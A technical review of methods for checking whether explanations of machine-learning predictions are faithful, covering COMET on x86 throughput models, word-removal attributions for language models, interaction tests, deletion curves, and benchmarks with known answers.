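Of the six candidates in the first round, only the dependency passes the threshold of 0.7. Every set of two features has coverage below 0.35, so the search drops them all and returns the dependency. With 20 copies per candidate, the dependency would typically have 19 successes and the number of instructions would have 9. By the simple formula, the dependency's lower limit is 0.74, so it passes. The upper limit for the number of instructions is 0.71, so the search would need a few more copies to rule it out.

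### How the edits influence the answer

Part of the dependency's score comes from the operations that COMET keeps along with it. Keeping instructions 3 and 4 without the dependency raises precision from 0.32 to 0.48, and keeping the dependency as well raises it to 0.97. The dependency clearly matters here, but an engineer couldn't tell that from the 0.97 alone. The same comparison can be run on Ithemal's 1.3-cycle prediction by keeping the `add` and the `mov` but letting their registers change. If precision stayed high, the two operations would explain the prediction, rather than the dependency between them.

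In the table, adding the number of instructions to the dependency lowers precision from 0.97 to 0.95, although the model's prediction for these copies never depends on that number. Holding the number fixed prevents COMET from deleting instructions, so it replaces more of them, and some replacements are slow.

The rule against deletion matters most for operations that have no substitute. Chaudhary and colleagues give the example of `lea`, which computes an address. No other x86 operation behaves like it, so COMET can delete it but can't replace it. When the number of instructions is fixed, COMET can't delete it either, so every copy contains the original `lea`. COMET explained Ithemal's prediction for the division block by the number of instructions alone, but line 3 of that block is a `lea`, and all the copies used for that explanation kept it.

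The deletion rate also affects which feature COMET chooses when several pass. Under the assumptions of the worked example, the coverage of the number of instructions is 0.835 raised to the power of that number, which is 0.49 for four instructions and 0.16 for ten. The coverage of a dependency is 0.35 whatever the block's length. If both features pass, COMET will therefore choose the number of instructions in blocks of up to five instructions and the dependency in longer ones. If COMET deleted half of the changed instructions instead of a third, the coverage of the number of instructions in a four-instruction block would fall from 0.49 to 0.32. These effects don't come from the model, so anyone who compares how often two models' explanations name each type of feature should use the same blocks and settings for both.

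### Removing words from text

Text is easier to edit than machine code because a sentence with a missing word is still a possible input, but the choice of edit affects the results. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) compares two edits on decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each permitted answer in one pass without writing any text. One edit deletes a word, and the other replaces it with a mask, a placeholder that keeps the word's position.

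The comparison used Tev1-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, and 100 inputs. In 60 of these, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other 40 were invented notes about emergency patients. Delaunay ranked the words of each input with several methods, removed the top-ranked 1% to 50%, and averaged the drop in the probability of the original answer. A larger drop means that the ranking found words the model depends on. These are the results for the sentence pairs, with words and with subwords (the pieces into which the model itself splits text):

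| Ranking method | Words deleted | Words masked | Subwords deleted | Subwords masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.526 | 0.590 | 0.517 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.577 | 0.668 | 0.567 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.584 | 0.662 | 0.570 |
| KernelSHAP on log-odds | 0.664 | 0.598 | 0.666 | 0.586 |
| Random order | 0.195 | 0.297 | 0.226 | 0.317 |

Leave-one-out removes one word at a time. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of word combinations. The log-odds version estimates Shapley values for ln(p/(1 − p)) instead of the probability p.

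Masking reduced the drop for every real method but increased it for the random order, so the best method's lead over random shrank from 0.47 to 0.30. Delaunay's explanation is that models of this type never saw mask symbols in training. The random result supports this, because it suggests the symbols disturb the model wherever they appear. But the test favours deletion, because Delaunay built all the rankings by deleting words and used masks only to score them. Rankings built with masks might have done better in the masked test. It is safest to use the same edit to compute an explanation and to check it, and to include a random ranking in the check.

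Words and subwords gave almost the same results. Delaunay reports that every method stayed within 0.03. This is true of the real methods, but the random order moved by up to 0.045. With so little difference, words are the better choice because readers can understand them, whereas the model's own units may split a blood pressure reading such as "68/40" into several pieces. Words also allow comparisons between models that split text differently.

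Removing words one at a time, called leave-one-out, can fail badly when several words support the same answer. One note described a patient with sudden facial droop and slurred speech. Tev1-4B, a larger model, gave a probability of 0.987 that he needed immediate care, and deleting any single word changed that probability by less than 0.01. Leave-one-out therefore ranked "minutes" first and "glasses" third. LIME and the log-odds version of KernelSHAP, which remove many words at once, both had "droop", "slurred" and "sudden" as their top three. COMET also changes many features at once, so it avoids this failure.

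Each explanation requires many queries. Delaunay used 512 combinations per explanation, which took 13 to 54 seconds on the faster decision models and 290 seconds on a slower one with 9 billion parameters. A general language model that reasons in writing before answering took 18 to 29 seconds for a single query, so 512 queries would take about two and a half to four hours. Fewer combinations might be enough for a rough ranking, but in Delaunay's check on ten inputs, even 512 didn't fully reproduce the ranking from 1,024. The correlation was 0.86 for the log-odds version and 0.79 for LIME.

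### From sentences to words

Long documents need more queries still. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, reduce the number with a method named MExGen, which starts with large units and splits only the important ones:

1. Divide the input into sentences and score each one.
2. Split the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words. For summaries, the researchers split up to three sentences into phrases. For questions about a paragraph, they split one sentence into words.
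3. Score the new, mixed set of units, leaving the other sentences whole.

MExGen also has to turn the model's written output into a number. If the model's token probabilities are available, MExGen uses the average log probability of the original output's tokens. Otherwise, it measures how similar the new output is to the original, so it also works on models that return only text.

The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of units. C-LIME, one of MExGen's scoring methods, fits a linear surrogate to ten changed copies per unit, changing at most three units in each copy. Suppose a document has 20 sentences of 25 words each. Scoring all 500 words would take 5,000 queries, while scoring the sentences takes 200. If three sentences are then split into five phrases each, the second round scores 32 units (15 phrases and the 17 remaining sentences) and takes 320 queries, for a total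 of 520.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's standard method for text. They gave PartitionSHAP about as many queries as C-LIME or L-SHAP, whichever used more. L-SHAP is a version of the Shapley value that changes only nearby units together. The scores measure how far the output moved as the researchers removed the top-ranked 20% of the text. Higher scores are better, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

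| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Short summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| News summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| News summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP in every row, but by a wide margin only on DistilBart, the smallest of the three models. Even leave-one-out, which uses only one query per unit, did much better than PartitionSHAP on DistilBart, so most of the gain there probably comes from the choice of units rather than how C-LIME scores them. On Flan-UL2, which has 20 billion parameters, leave-one-out did worse than PartitionSHAP, so the scoring method matters more.

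These models are old, but researchers still use the method. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applied it to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, again scoring sentences first and then the words of the top sentence.

Starting with sentences can also miss the text that contains the answer. If two sentences both state the date that a question asks for, removing only one changes nothing, so leave-one-out scores both near zero and MExGen splits neither. C-LIME sometimes removes both at once, so it can detect their effect. L-SHAP can't if the sentences are far apart, because in these experiments it combined a unit only with others up to two places away. An engineer who gets low scores for every sentence should remove several together before concluding that the document didn't matter.

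Readers may not care much about the extra detail. In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, 56% preferred the mixed explanation and 44% preferred sentences alone, a difference that could be due to chance. *CafGa* (Boyle, 2025) lets users choose the units themselves, and participants in a user study rated its results more useful than those of MExGen and PartitionSHAP.

### Finding interactions with fewer queries

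None of these scores shows which words work together. The pair test from the procedure for choosing features takes four queries. It also works for two words, a and b, with all the other words removed:

interaction = v(a and b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

where v is the model's output when only the named words are present. If either word is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, the result is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If the model needs both, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A negative result therefore indicates redundancy, and a positive one indicates that the words work in combination.

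Delaunay tested this on models given rules containing code words, such as classifying a patient as needing immediate care if the note mentioned either of two words. A 40-word note has 780 pairs of words and about 10¹² combinations, so Delaunay took the five words with the highest individual scores, ran all 32 combinations of them, and averaged each pair's interaction across contexts. The table shows how often this found both the right words and the right kind of rule, pooled over six decision models.

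| Rule | Using probabilities | Using log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two words | 87.7% | 97.5% |
| Any of three words | 82.5% | 96.3% |
| Both of two words | 100% | 91.1% |

Log-odds help with redundant words because probabilities close to 1 hardly change when one of the words is removed. They do worse when the model needs both words, because tiny differences between probabilities close to 0 become large differences in log-odds. The four-query test got the sign right in at least 98% of cases for the two-word rules on either scale, so an engineer can run it first and choose the scale afterwards. But the five-word shortcut works only if the right words already rank near the top by individual score.

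The results also show that testing pairs with the rest of the input in place, as the earlier procedure for choosing features does, can miss interactions. If any one of three words is enough, removing two still leaves the third, so the test gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. When Delaunay estimated interactions by leaving words out in this way, 20% of the three-word rules came out correctly, compared with 79% of the two-word rules. Engineers should therefore run the test twice, once with the other features present and once with them removed. This is easy for basic blocks, because two instructions alone are still a valid block.

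Larger groups need a different approach. ProxySPEX (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) runs the language model on inputs with random parts masked, then trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict its outputs. Querying the trees takes almost no compute, so the method looks for interactions in them instead of in the language model. It relies on the observation that when a large group of features interacts, smaller groups within it usually interact too, which makes the pattern easier for trees to learn. Its predecessor, SPEX, could handle about a thousand features but needed tens of thousands of model runs. ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many, and reproduced the model's outputs about 20% more faithfully than attributions without interactions. *JoPA* (2025) also uses a randomised search to look for the combination of prompt parts that jointly produces an output.

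The trees in ProxySPEX are a surrogate for the language model, so they may contain interactions that the language model doesn't have. An engineer can check a pair of features with four queries to the language model and a group of three with eight.

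## Measuring faithfulness against the model's outputs

When nobody knows the true reasons for a model's outputs, an engineer can test an explanation only indirectly, by querying the model and checking whether its outputs match what the explanation implies. The common checks test different implications, so an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

### Precision on fresh perturbations

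Precision is easy to estimate for any of COMET's explanations. If the prediction stays within half a cycle of the original for m of n perturbations that keep the named features, then

precision ≈ m / n.

The perturbations should be new, because COMET's search picks a feature set partly for doing well on the perturbations already tested, and some of that success may be luck. With a thousand new perturbations, an estimate of 0.79 would have a margin of error of about 0.025, and the test would take about eight seconds with Ithemal.

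Chaudhary and colleagues ran COMET on 200 random blocks of 4 to 10 instructions from BHive, a collection of x86 blocks from real programs. These are the averages:

| Model and chip | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ithemal, Haswell | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Ithemal, Skylake | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| uiCA, Haswell | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| uiCA, Skylake | 0.79 | 0.18 |

A precision of 0.79 means that about one in five perturbations that keep the named features still moves the prediction by more than half a cycle. COMET accepts a feature set only if its estimated precision is above 0.7, so the average was bound to be about 0.7 or higher. Chaudhary and colleagues are therefore too generous when they call these values fairly high and take them as a sign that COMET's accuracy on their simple cost model carries over to Ithemal and uiCA.

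The paper also doesn't report how often the prediction stays close when COMET keeps no features. That rate may be high for a fast block, where half a cycle is a wide tolerance. An explanation with a precision of 0.79 adds little if 65% of unrestricted perturbations already stay close, but a lot if only 30% do. An engineer should measure this rate for each block, along with the precision of random feature sets with similar coverage.

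A coverage of 0.19 means that about 1,900 of the 10,000 perturbations sampled for a block contain the explanation's features. Chaudhary and colleagues describe this as the explanation generalizing to 1,900 blocks, but these are all altered copies of one block, so the coverage figure is weak evidence that the explanation applies to other code. A better test would be to search BHive's roughly 300,000 blocks for those that come from other programs and contain the same features, and count how many get a similar prediction.

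### Deletion and insertion curves

An attribution ranks features, so a check has to test the order. A deletion curve starts from the full input and replaces features one at a time, beginning with the highest score. An insertion curve starts with every feature replaced and restores them in the same order. After k steps, the outputs are

D(k) = f(x with its top k features replaced)

I(k) = f(x with only its top k features present)

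A good ranking makes D fall quickly and I rise quickly, so the area under the curve should be small for deletion and large for insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) describes both scores, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single number. These scores suit a class probability, which should fall as evidence is removed. Removing an instruction can raise or lower a cost model's predicted cycle count, so for cost models it makes more sense to plot the size of the change.

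The result depends on the value that replaces a removed feature. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) proves that a feature already equal to the replacement value can't improve either score, however much the model relies on it. For example, if removed pixels are set to black, a classifier that recognises pandas by their black ears will appear not to use the ears.

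Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ranked more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, using replacements such as zeros, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking changed greatly with the replacement. They prove that this can happen even with a linear model. For example, if f = 3a + b with a = 1 and b = 5, setting a to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting b to zero lowers it by 5, so b matters more under that replacement. Adding random noise to a changes the output three times as much as adding the same noise to b, so a matters more under this one.

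Insertion rankings were much more stable, but they may only reflect which method most quickly produces images like those the classifier normally receives. Insertion starts from a blank image, and about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the classifier's normal inputs. Picard and colleagues also found that the replacements that removed the most information tended to produce the least natural images. Their own replacement improves this trade-off, but it requires access to the classifier's internal layers.

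A metric can also favour an explanation method that edits the input in the same way the metric does. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) warns of this in one of its own metrics, which blanks out the same windows of an electrical signal as the explanation method it evaluates. Using the same edit is reasonable for checking whether one explanation correctly describes the effects of that edit, but a comparison between methods should include an edit that none of them used.

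### Removing the most and the least important parts

Another approach gives an explanation two scores, one for the features it names and one for the rest. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set out the usual pair. For a set R of named features and a model output s,

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

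A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important features should lower the output, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those features should nearly preserve the output. Fid+ and Fid− are a similar pair of measures. PGI and PGU are another, but they add random changes to the important and unimportant features, respectively, instead of removing them.

COMET's precision is similar to sufficiency because COMET keeps the named features and randomly changes some of the others. An engineer has to test comprehensiveness separately.

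Comprehensiveness misses a feature when another feature would produce the same prediction without it. In the earlier tie between a dependency and the number of instructions, for example, the dependency would score zero. An explanation can easily score well on sufficiency, however, by naming too many features.

Fid+ and Fid− don't necessarily penalise an explanation for including more than the model needs. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) compares two explanations of the same image of a digit, one that marks a small area and one that also marks many pixels the model doesn't need. Both score 0.876 on Fid+, and the larger one does slightly better on Fid−, with 0.011 against 0.018. Their deletion scores are identical and their insertion scores are nearly identical. On the paper's own metric, which subtracts a penalty for size, the smaller explanation scores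 0.617 and the larger one −0.019. Engineers using scores without such a penalty should compare only explanations of similar size.

### Comparing coarse and fine explanations

Suppose a model outputs 1 for a text with two sentences of four words each. The output is the sum of the words' contributions, which are 0.5 for word 1, 0.3 for word 2, 0.2 for word 5 and 0 for the rest. An explanation that scores each word by its contribution is exactly right, and so is one that scores the sentences, giving 0.8 to the first and 0.2 to the second.

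| Test | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in output after removing the top feature | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Drop after removing four words in total | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Average drop after removing four words at random, or one sentence at random | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The sentence-level explanation scores better when the test removes each explanation's top feature, but only because this removes four words instead of one. The word-level explanation scores better on area because the test can remove word 5 before the useless words 3 and 4. Neither result shows that one explanation is more faithful.

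To compare the two explanations fairly, the engineer should remove the same amount of input for each and include a randomly chosen part of the input of the same size and shape. This measures how precisely each explanation locates the input that matters. To check whether the scores are accurate, the engineer should compare each drop in the model's output with the drop that the scores predict. Here they match for both explanations.

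Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, matched the amounts in this way for single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans. For each input, they counted the distinct tokens in the top span explanations and removed or kept the same number for the other types. Their 12 comparisons covered two language models, two datasets and three ways of computing the scores. Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in seven comparisons and token pairs in five, while spans had the best sufficiency in seven.

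Sun and colleagues suggest that spans include context that the model doesn't need but that makes the remaining text more coherent. Their random baseline picked scattered tokens, so we can't tell from it how much of the advantage comes from keeping neighbouring words together. A comparison with random spans of the same length would measure this.

Another option is to score every method at the same resolution. The study of electrical signals does this by averaging each method's scores over the same blocks of 64 samples before deleting anything. Neither approach works for COMET's instruction count, which has no text of its own to delete. An engineer can instead compare the precision of feature sets with similar coverage.

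### Predictors built from explanations

A surrogate can be tested more directly, by comparing its outputs with the model's on new inputs. The tests of Agua counted matching outputs. For models that predict numbers, the usual measure is

R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − f̄)²

where f is the model, g the surrogate and f̄ the model's average output. A perfect match scores 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

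Large values can dominate R². If 95 blocks take 1 cycle and five take 40, a surrogate that is exact on the slow blocks but wrong by half a cycle on every fast one still has an R² of 0.997. A cost model therefore needs a measure of percentage error as well. A flexible surrogate can also learn to imitate the model without the explanation contributing much.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, avoid this second problem by building a predictor directly from the explanation, with almost nothing to fit:

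1. **Get one curve per feature.** A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the average prediction when a feature takes each value and the others stay as they are in the data. Accumulated local effects (ALE) add up the changes in the prediction as the feature moves through narrow intervals. SHAP gives separate scores for each input, so Selbæk and Hammer sort the inputs into 20 bins by the feature's value and average the scores in each bin. For LIME, they first multiply each slope by the feature's distance from its average.
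2. **Add the curves.** For a new input, they read the height of each curve at the feature's value, add up the heights and add a constant to match the average prediction.
3. **Compare.** They calculate R² between this sum and the model's predictions on data that neither the model nor the explanation has used.

A low score can come from interactions in the model rather than a bad explanation. If f = x₁·x₂ and both inputs are independently −1 or 1 with equal probability, each PDP curve is flat and the score is 0, although the model uses both inputs. No other sum of single-feature curves could do better. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, adding the PDP curves gives the best possible additive summary of a model, so any shortfall in the score comes from interactions. When features are dependent, other methods can score higher than the PDP sum, and 48% of their results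 on real data did.

The study used 13 real datasets (on subjects such as wine quality, spam and concrete strength) and nine synthetic designs with controlled interactions and correlations. The researchers trained random forests, gradient boosting models, neural networks and support vector machines on each, and repeated everything on 20 random splits of the data. The table gives average R² on the real datasets. "Shuffled" means they reassigned the heights of each curve to random feature values, and "rescaled" means they fitted one multiplier per curve.

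| Method | Intact | Shuffled | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

The collapse after shuffling shows that the score responds to what the explanation contains. SHAP beat PDP on 12 of the 13 real datasets. It was slightly worse than PDP on all five synthetic designs with independent features, as the theory predicts. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that the ranking depends on how dependent the features are on each other.

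Rescaling narrows SHAP's lead over PDP from 0.096 to 0.018, so most of the lead comes from the size of the curves rather than their shape. LIME gains the most, because its fitting method shrinks its slopes. The researchers also ran a control with no explanation, in which they binned the model's own predictions by each feature and rescaled the curves. This control scored 0.781, above LIME and not far below PDP, ALE and SHAP. A high score after rescaling is therefore modest evidence that an explanation is faithful.

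The gain from rescaling can also serve as a quick warning that features are dependent. With independent features, the gain was within 0.4% of zero for three kinds of model, though random forests had a loss of 1.5% to 4.1%. At a correlation of 0.85, the gain ranged from 3.9% to 59%.

During development, a software detail reversed all the LIME explanations. LIME's standard software stores two copies of its coefficients for models that predict numbers, one with the signs flipped for display. The obvious way to read the coefficients returns the flipped copy. The resulting predictor moved in the wrong direction and scored worse than a constant. Selbæk and Hammer now guard against this by explaining a model whose output is known to rise with one feature and checking that the feature's coefficient is positive. Any engineer can run this test in a few minutes before trusting an explanation tool.

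The predictors also performed almost as well as the models on the original tasks. On the classification datasets, the models had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.917, and the predictors built from SHAP averaged 0.895. Selbæk and Hammer see this as support for explaining accurate black boxes. It fits Rudin's position about as well, because a readable additive model fitted directly to the data scored 0.900.

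COMET's explanations have no curves to add, but each can still be used to predict that any altered copy of the input will get about the same output from the model if it keeps the features the explanation lists. Precision is the accuracy of these predictions.

### Why explanation methods disagree

Two methods can give different scores for the same prediction without either making a mistake. *GRANITE*, a 2026 framework by Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues that only shares its name with the throughput predictor, traces such differences to interactions and dependent features. One of its examples is the model

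f = 3·X₁·X₂ + X₃ + 2·X₄

where X₂ and X₃ are each −1 or 1, X₁ averages zero, and X₄ tends to be higher when X₃ is 1. Take an input with X₁ = X₂ = X₃ = 1 and X₄ = 2. The table compares the scores over all inputs with the scores in a smaller region, which is X₂ = 1 for the first three rows and X₃ = 1 for the last two.

| Feature and method | All inputs | Region |
|---|---|---|
| X₁, added when no other feature is known | 0 | 3 |
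| X₁, Shapley value | 1.5 | 3 |
| X₁, removed from the full input | 3 | 3 |
| X₄, with X₃ drawn independently | 4 | 2 |
| X₄, with X₃ drawn to match X₄ | 4.96 | 2 |

The methods score X₁ differently because each gives it a different share of its interaction with X₂, and once X₂ is fixed, there is no interaction left to share. They score X₄ differently because a high X₄ makes X₃ = 1 more likely, and only one method counts that effect. Once X₃ is fixed, X₄ gives no further information about it.

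GRANITE finds such regions automatically. It measures the gap between two methods' scores, tries splitting the data at different values of each feature, keeps the split that reduces the gap most, and repeats. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, one important split separated working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon. After three rounds of splitting, which give at most eight regions, 2% to 16% of the original gap remained, depending on the model and the methods compared.

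Agreement within a region doesn't make a score more faithful. The score for X₄ fell to 2, a value that neither method gave at first, because the input is now compared with others where X₃ = 1. Splitting changes what the scores measure, and both methods give the same result for the new quantity. GRANITE defines disagreement as a difference caused by these two factors, so its definition doesn't cover differences from random sampling or errors like the flipped LIME signs. Effects that change smoothly may need many regions, which makes the explanation harder to read. For a throughput model, an engineer could start by separating blocks that contain a division from those that don't.

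### How far the metrics agree

Metrics disagree for similar reasons. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features whose output is 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions using comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, which is the average of

(change predicted by the scores − actual change)²

over a set of edits, here the four single removals. The first two metrics use only the two highest-scoring features.

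| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution scores best on each metric, though none of the measurements is wrong. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation claims, so the choice of metric has to depend on how people will use the explanation. Someone who will change one instruction needs accurate predictions for single changes, which infidelity can test, while someone who will remove several instructions together needs the comprehensiveness metric.

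*DocXEval* (2026) compared how metrics ranked explanation methods for models that read documents. Five metrics produced strongly correlated rankings, including a version of the deletion score, sufficiency and faithfulness correlation, which removes random sets of features and correlates the change in output with the sum of their scores. Infidelity and monotonicity didn't correlate with the rest. Infidelity probably differs partly because it depends on the size of the scores. Doubling every score changes infidelity but not a deletion curve. The agreement among the other metrics is also weaker evidence than it looks, since metrics that all remove features can share the same errors.

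Selbæk and Hammer tested metrics against a known answer by damaging explanations. They added noise to the curves or shuffled them, then measured how often each metric rated the intact version as better. Guessing would score 0.5. The average score also includes two higher noise levels.

| Metric | Mild noise | Shuffled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
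| R² of the predictor built from the explanation | 0.932 | 0.995 | 0.967 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.956 | 0.958 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.347 | 0.738 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.346 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.283 | 0.324 |

The paper's own metric did about as well as faithfulness correlation, and the difference could be due to chance. Infidelity usually gave a better score to the shuffled explanation. Sparseness and complexity, which reward explanations that concentrate on a few features, gave a better score to the damaged version at every level, because noise tends to exaggerate a few features' scores. Max-sensitivity did well, but it measures only how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so an explanation that gave the same feature scores for every input would get a perfect result.

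*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. For a COMET explanation, the metrics could be precision on fresh perturbations, precision with no features kept, and the change in the prediction when the named features are removed.

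## Testing the explanation method on models whose reasons are known

An engineer can test an explainer more directly by running it on a model simple enough that the correct explanation is known. The engineer writes or trains such a model, works out the correct explanation for each test input, runs the explainer with the same access it would have to a real model, and counts how often the explainer is right.

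*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates the features that determine the true label from those that influence the model's prediction. Only the second kind can test faithfulness, because a faithful explanation describes the model rather than the data. Explanations marked by human annotators test plausibility instead, because a model may have learned a spurious correlation that no annotator would mark (*Unifying VXAI*, 2025).

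### COMET's test model

Chaudhary and colleagues measured COMET's accuracy on their own simple cost model, the one in the earlier example of a tie between a dependency and the number of instructions. For a block β of n instructions, it predicts

C(β) = max{ n/4, cost of each instruction, cost of each dependency }

The number of instructions, n, has a cost of n/4. The cost of each instruction is its measured throughput on the chip, taken from a public table. The cost of a read-after-write dependency is the sum of the costs of its two instructions, and other dependencies have a cost of zero.

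The true explanation is the set of all features whose cost equals the model's prediction, C(β). In the block of `add`, `mov` and `pop`, suppose the first two instructions each have a cost of 0.25 cycles and `pop` has a cost of 0.5. The number of instructions then has a cost of 0.75, while the dependency and `pop` each have a cost of 0.5. The model predicts 0.75, so the true explanation contains only the number of instructions. COMET would be wrong to name the dependency for this model, although it did so when explaining Ithemal's prediction for the same block.

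An explanation counts as accurate if it includes at least one true feature and no false ones. In the earlier tie, COMET's explanation could include either feature or both, but adding a third would make it inaccurate.

Chaudhary and colleagues ran the test on 200 blocks of 4 to 10 instructions, with separate instruction costs for Haswell and Skylake:

| Explanation | Haswell | Skylake |
|---|---|---|
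| COMET | 96.9% | 98.0% |
| Fixed guess | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| Random guess | 26.6% | 26.6% |

The fixed guess is always the first feature of the type that is most often true across the 200 blocks. The random guess includes features according to how often their type is true. COMET's figures are averages over five runs, whose results varied by less than one percentage point.

### How hard the test was

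A fixed guess that ignores the model is right for nearly three quarters of the blocks, so most of the test is easy. The guess was probably the number of instructions. Many common instructions take about a quarter of a cycle, so a dependency between two of them counts for about half a cycle, while the number of instructions accounts for a full cycle even in the shortest blocks.

COMET also did well on the harder blocks, where the fixed guess failed. These made up 27.7% of the Haswell blocks, and COMET's overall score was 24.6 points higher than the fixed guess's. Even if the fixed guess also failed on every block that COMET got wrong, COMET was right on at least 89% of the harder blocks. The same calculation gives at least 92% for Skylake. These results show that the search works when the true reason is on its list.

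But the test model uses exactly the features that COMET can name. It also takes a maximum, so keeping one true feature stops the prediction from falling. This suits a method that looks for sufficient features. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that real cost models probably use complex functions of these features, and that COMET can only approximate a reason that its features don't capture.

Chaudhary and colleagues tuned COMET on the Haswell version of this same model, so the settings were not independent of the test either. The Skylake result suggests that the settings don't depend on one chip's costs, but both versions share the same formula. In this test, a prediction counted as close if it was within a quarter of a cycle, half the margin allowed for Ithemal and uiCA.

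### Harder test models

A harder test could use a model that depends on a feature missing from COMET's list, for example by predicting one cycle per memory write. For a block with two writes, a good explainer should name the two instructions that write to memory, the closest available answer. If no listed features approximate the missing one, it should report that it found no short explanation. COMET can't do this, because the set of all features always passes its precision test. The scorer could instead set a minimum coverage in advance and treat any explanation with lower coverage as "none found".

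Facile, a predictor from Abel and colleagues, could provide realistic cases of this kind, because an engineer can see which limit determined each prediction. For the block of `add`, `mov` and `pop`, the `add` instruction's dependency on itself sets a higher limit than instruction issue does. COMET lists only dependencies between two different instructions within the block, so its best possible answer is the `add` instruction.

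Interactions between features need a separate test. Suppose a model predicts 3 cycles if a block has both of two features or neither of them, and 1 cycle otherwise. The original block has both, and each survives independently in half of the perturbations. Precision is then 0.5 if neither feature or only one is kept, and 1 if both are. A good explainer should return the pair, but COMET's search can miss it because neither feature raises precision by itself. A rule that gives 3 cycles only when both features are present is easier for the search, because keeping one feature raises precision from 0.25 to 0.5 and keeping both raises it to 1. The test should include both rules.

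The reason can also be more specific than any listed feature. For example, a model might predict 36 cycles for a 64-bit division and 10 for a 32-bit one. COMET's features include the division instruction but not its width, and its edits never change operand size. The correct explanation at this granularity is the division instruction, and one that gives only the number of instructions is wrong. The engineer can then change the width by hand to find the exact cause.

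### Benchmarks with known answers

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built a set of small neural networks by hand, each with one known behaviour, to use like unit tests in software. The table gives the mean squared error of three attribution methods that need only query access:

| Behaviour | LIME | KernelSHAP | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
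| One feature cancels another | 0.179 | 0.470 | 0.055 |
| One feature changes another's weight | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.073 |
| Logical AND | 0.064 | 0.355 | 0.010 |

All three methods were perfect on the weighted sum, but none was perfect on the other behaviours. KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same quantity, so the large gap between them is probably estimation error. Some of the remaining error may come from how Lee and colleagues defined the correct scores. They derived them by setting inputs to a baseline value, usually zero, which can give different scores from Shapley values when features interact.

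The benchmark also exposed a fault in the popular library Captum. Its version of DeepLIFT, a method that uses the network's internals, had an error of 62.9 on a model where it should have had almost none, because Captum applied a normalisation step at the wrong point. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. A test with a known answer can quickly catch faults like this one and the reversed signs in LIME's software.

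Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine explanation methods on trained models. For images, they used silhouettes of artificial birds and defined the importance of a wing or beak as the change in the model's output when they removed it. The model's training data included birds with missing parts, so the edited images resembled ones it was trained on. They turned the same outlines into time series and built a table with three numerical features. On a similarity score where 1 is perfect, the best method reached 0.38 for images, 0.52 for time series and 0.98 for the table.

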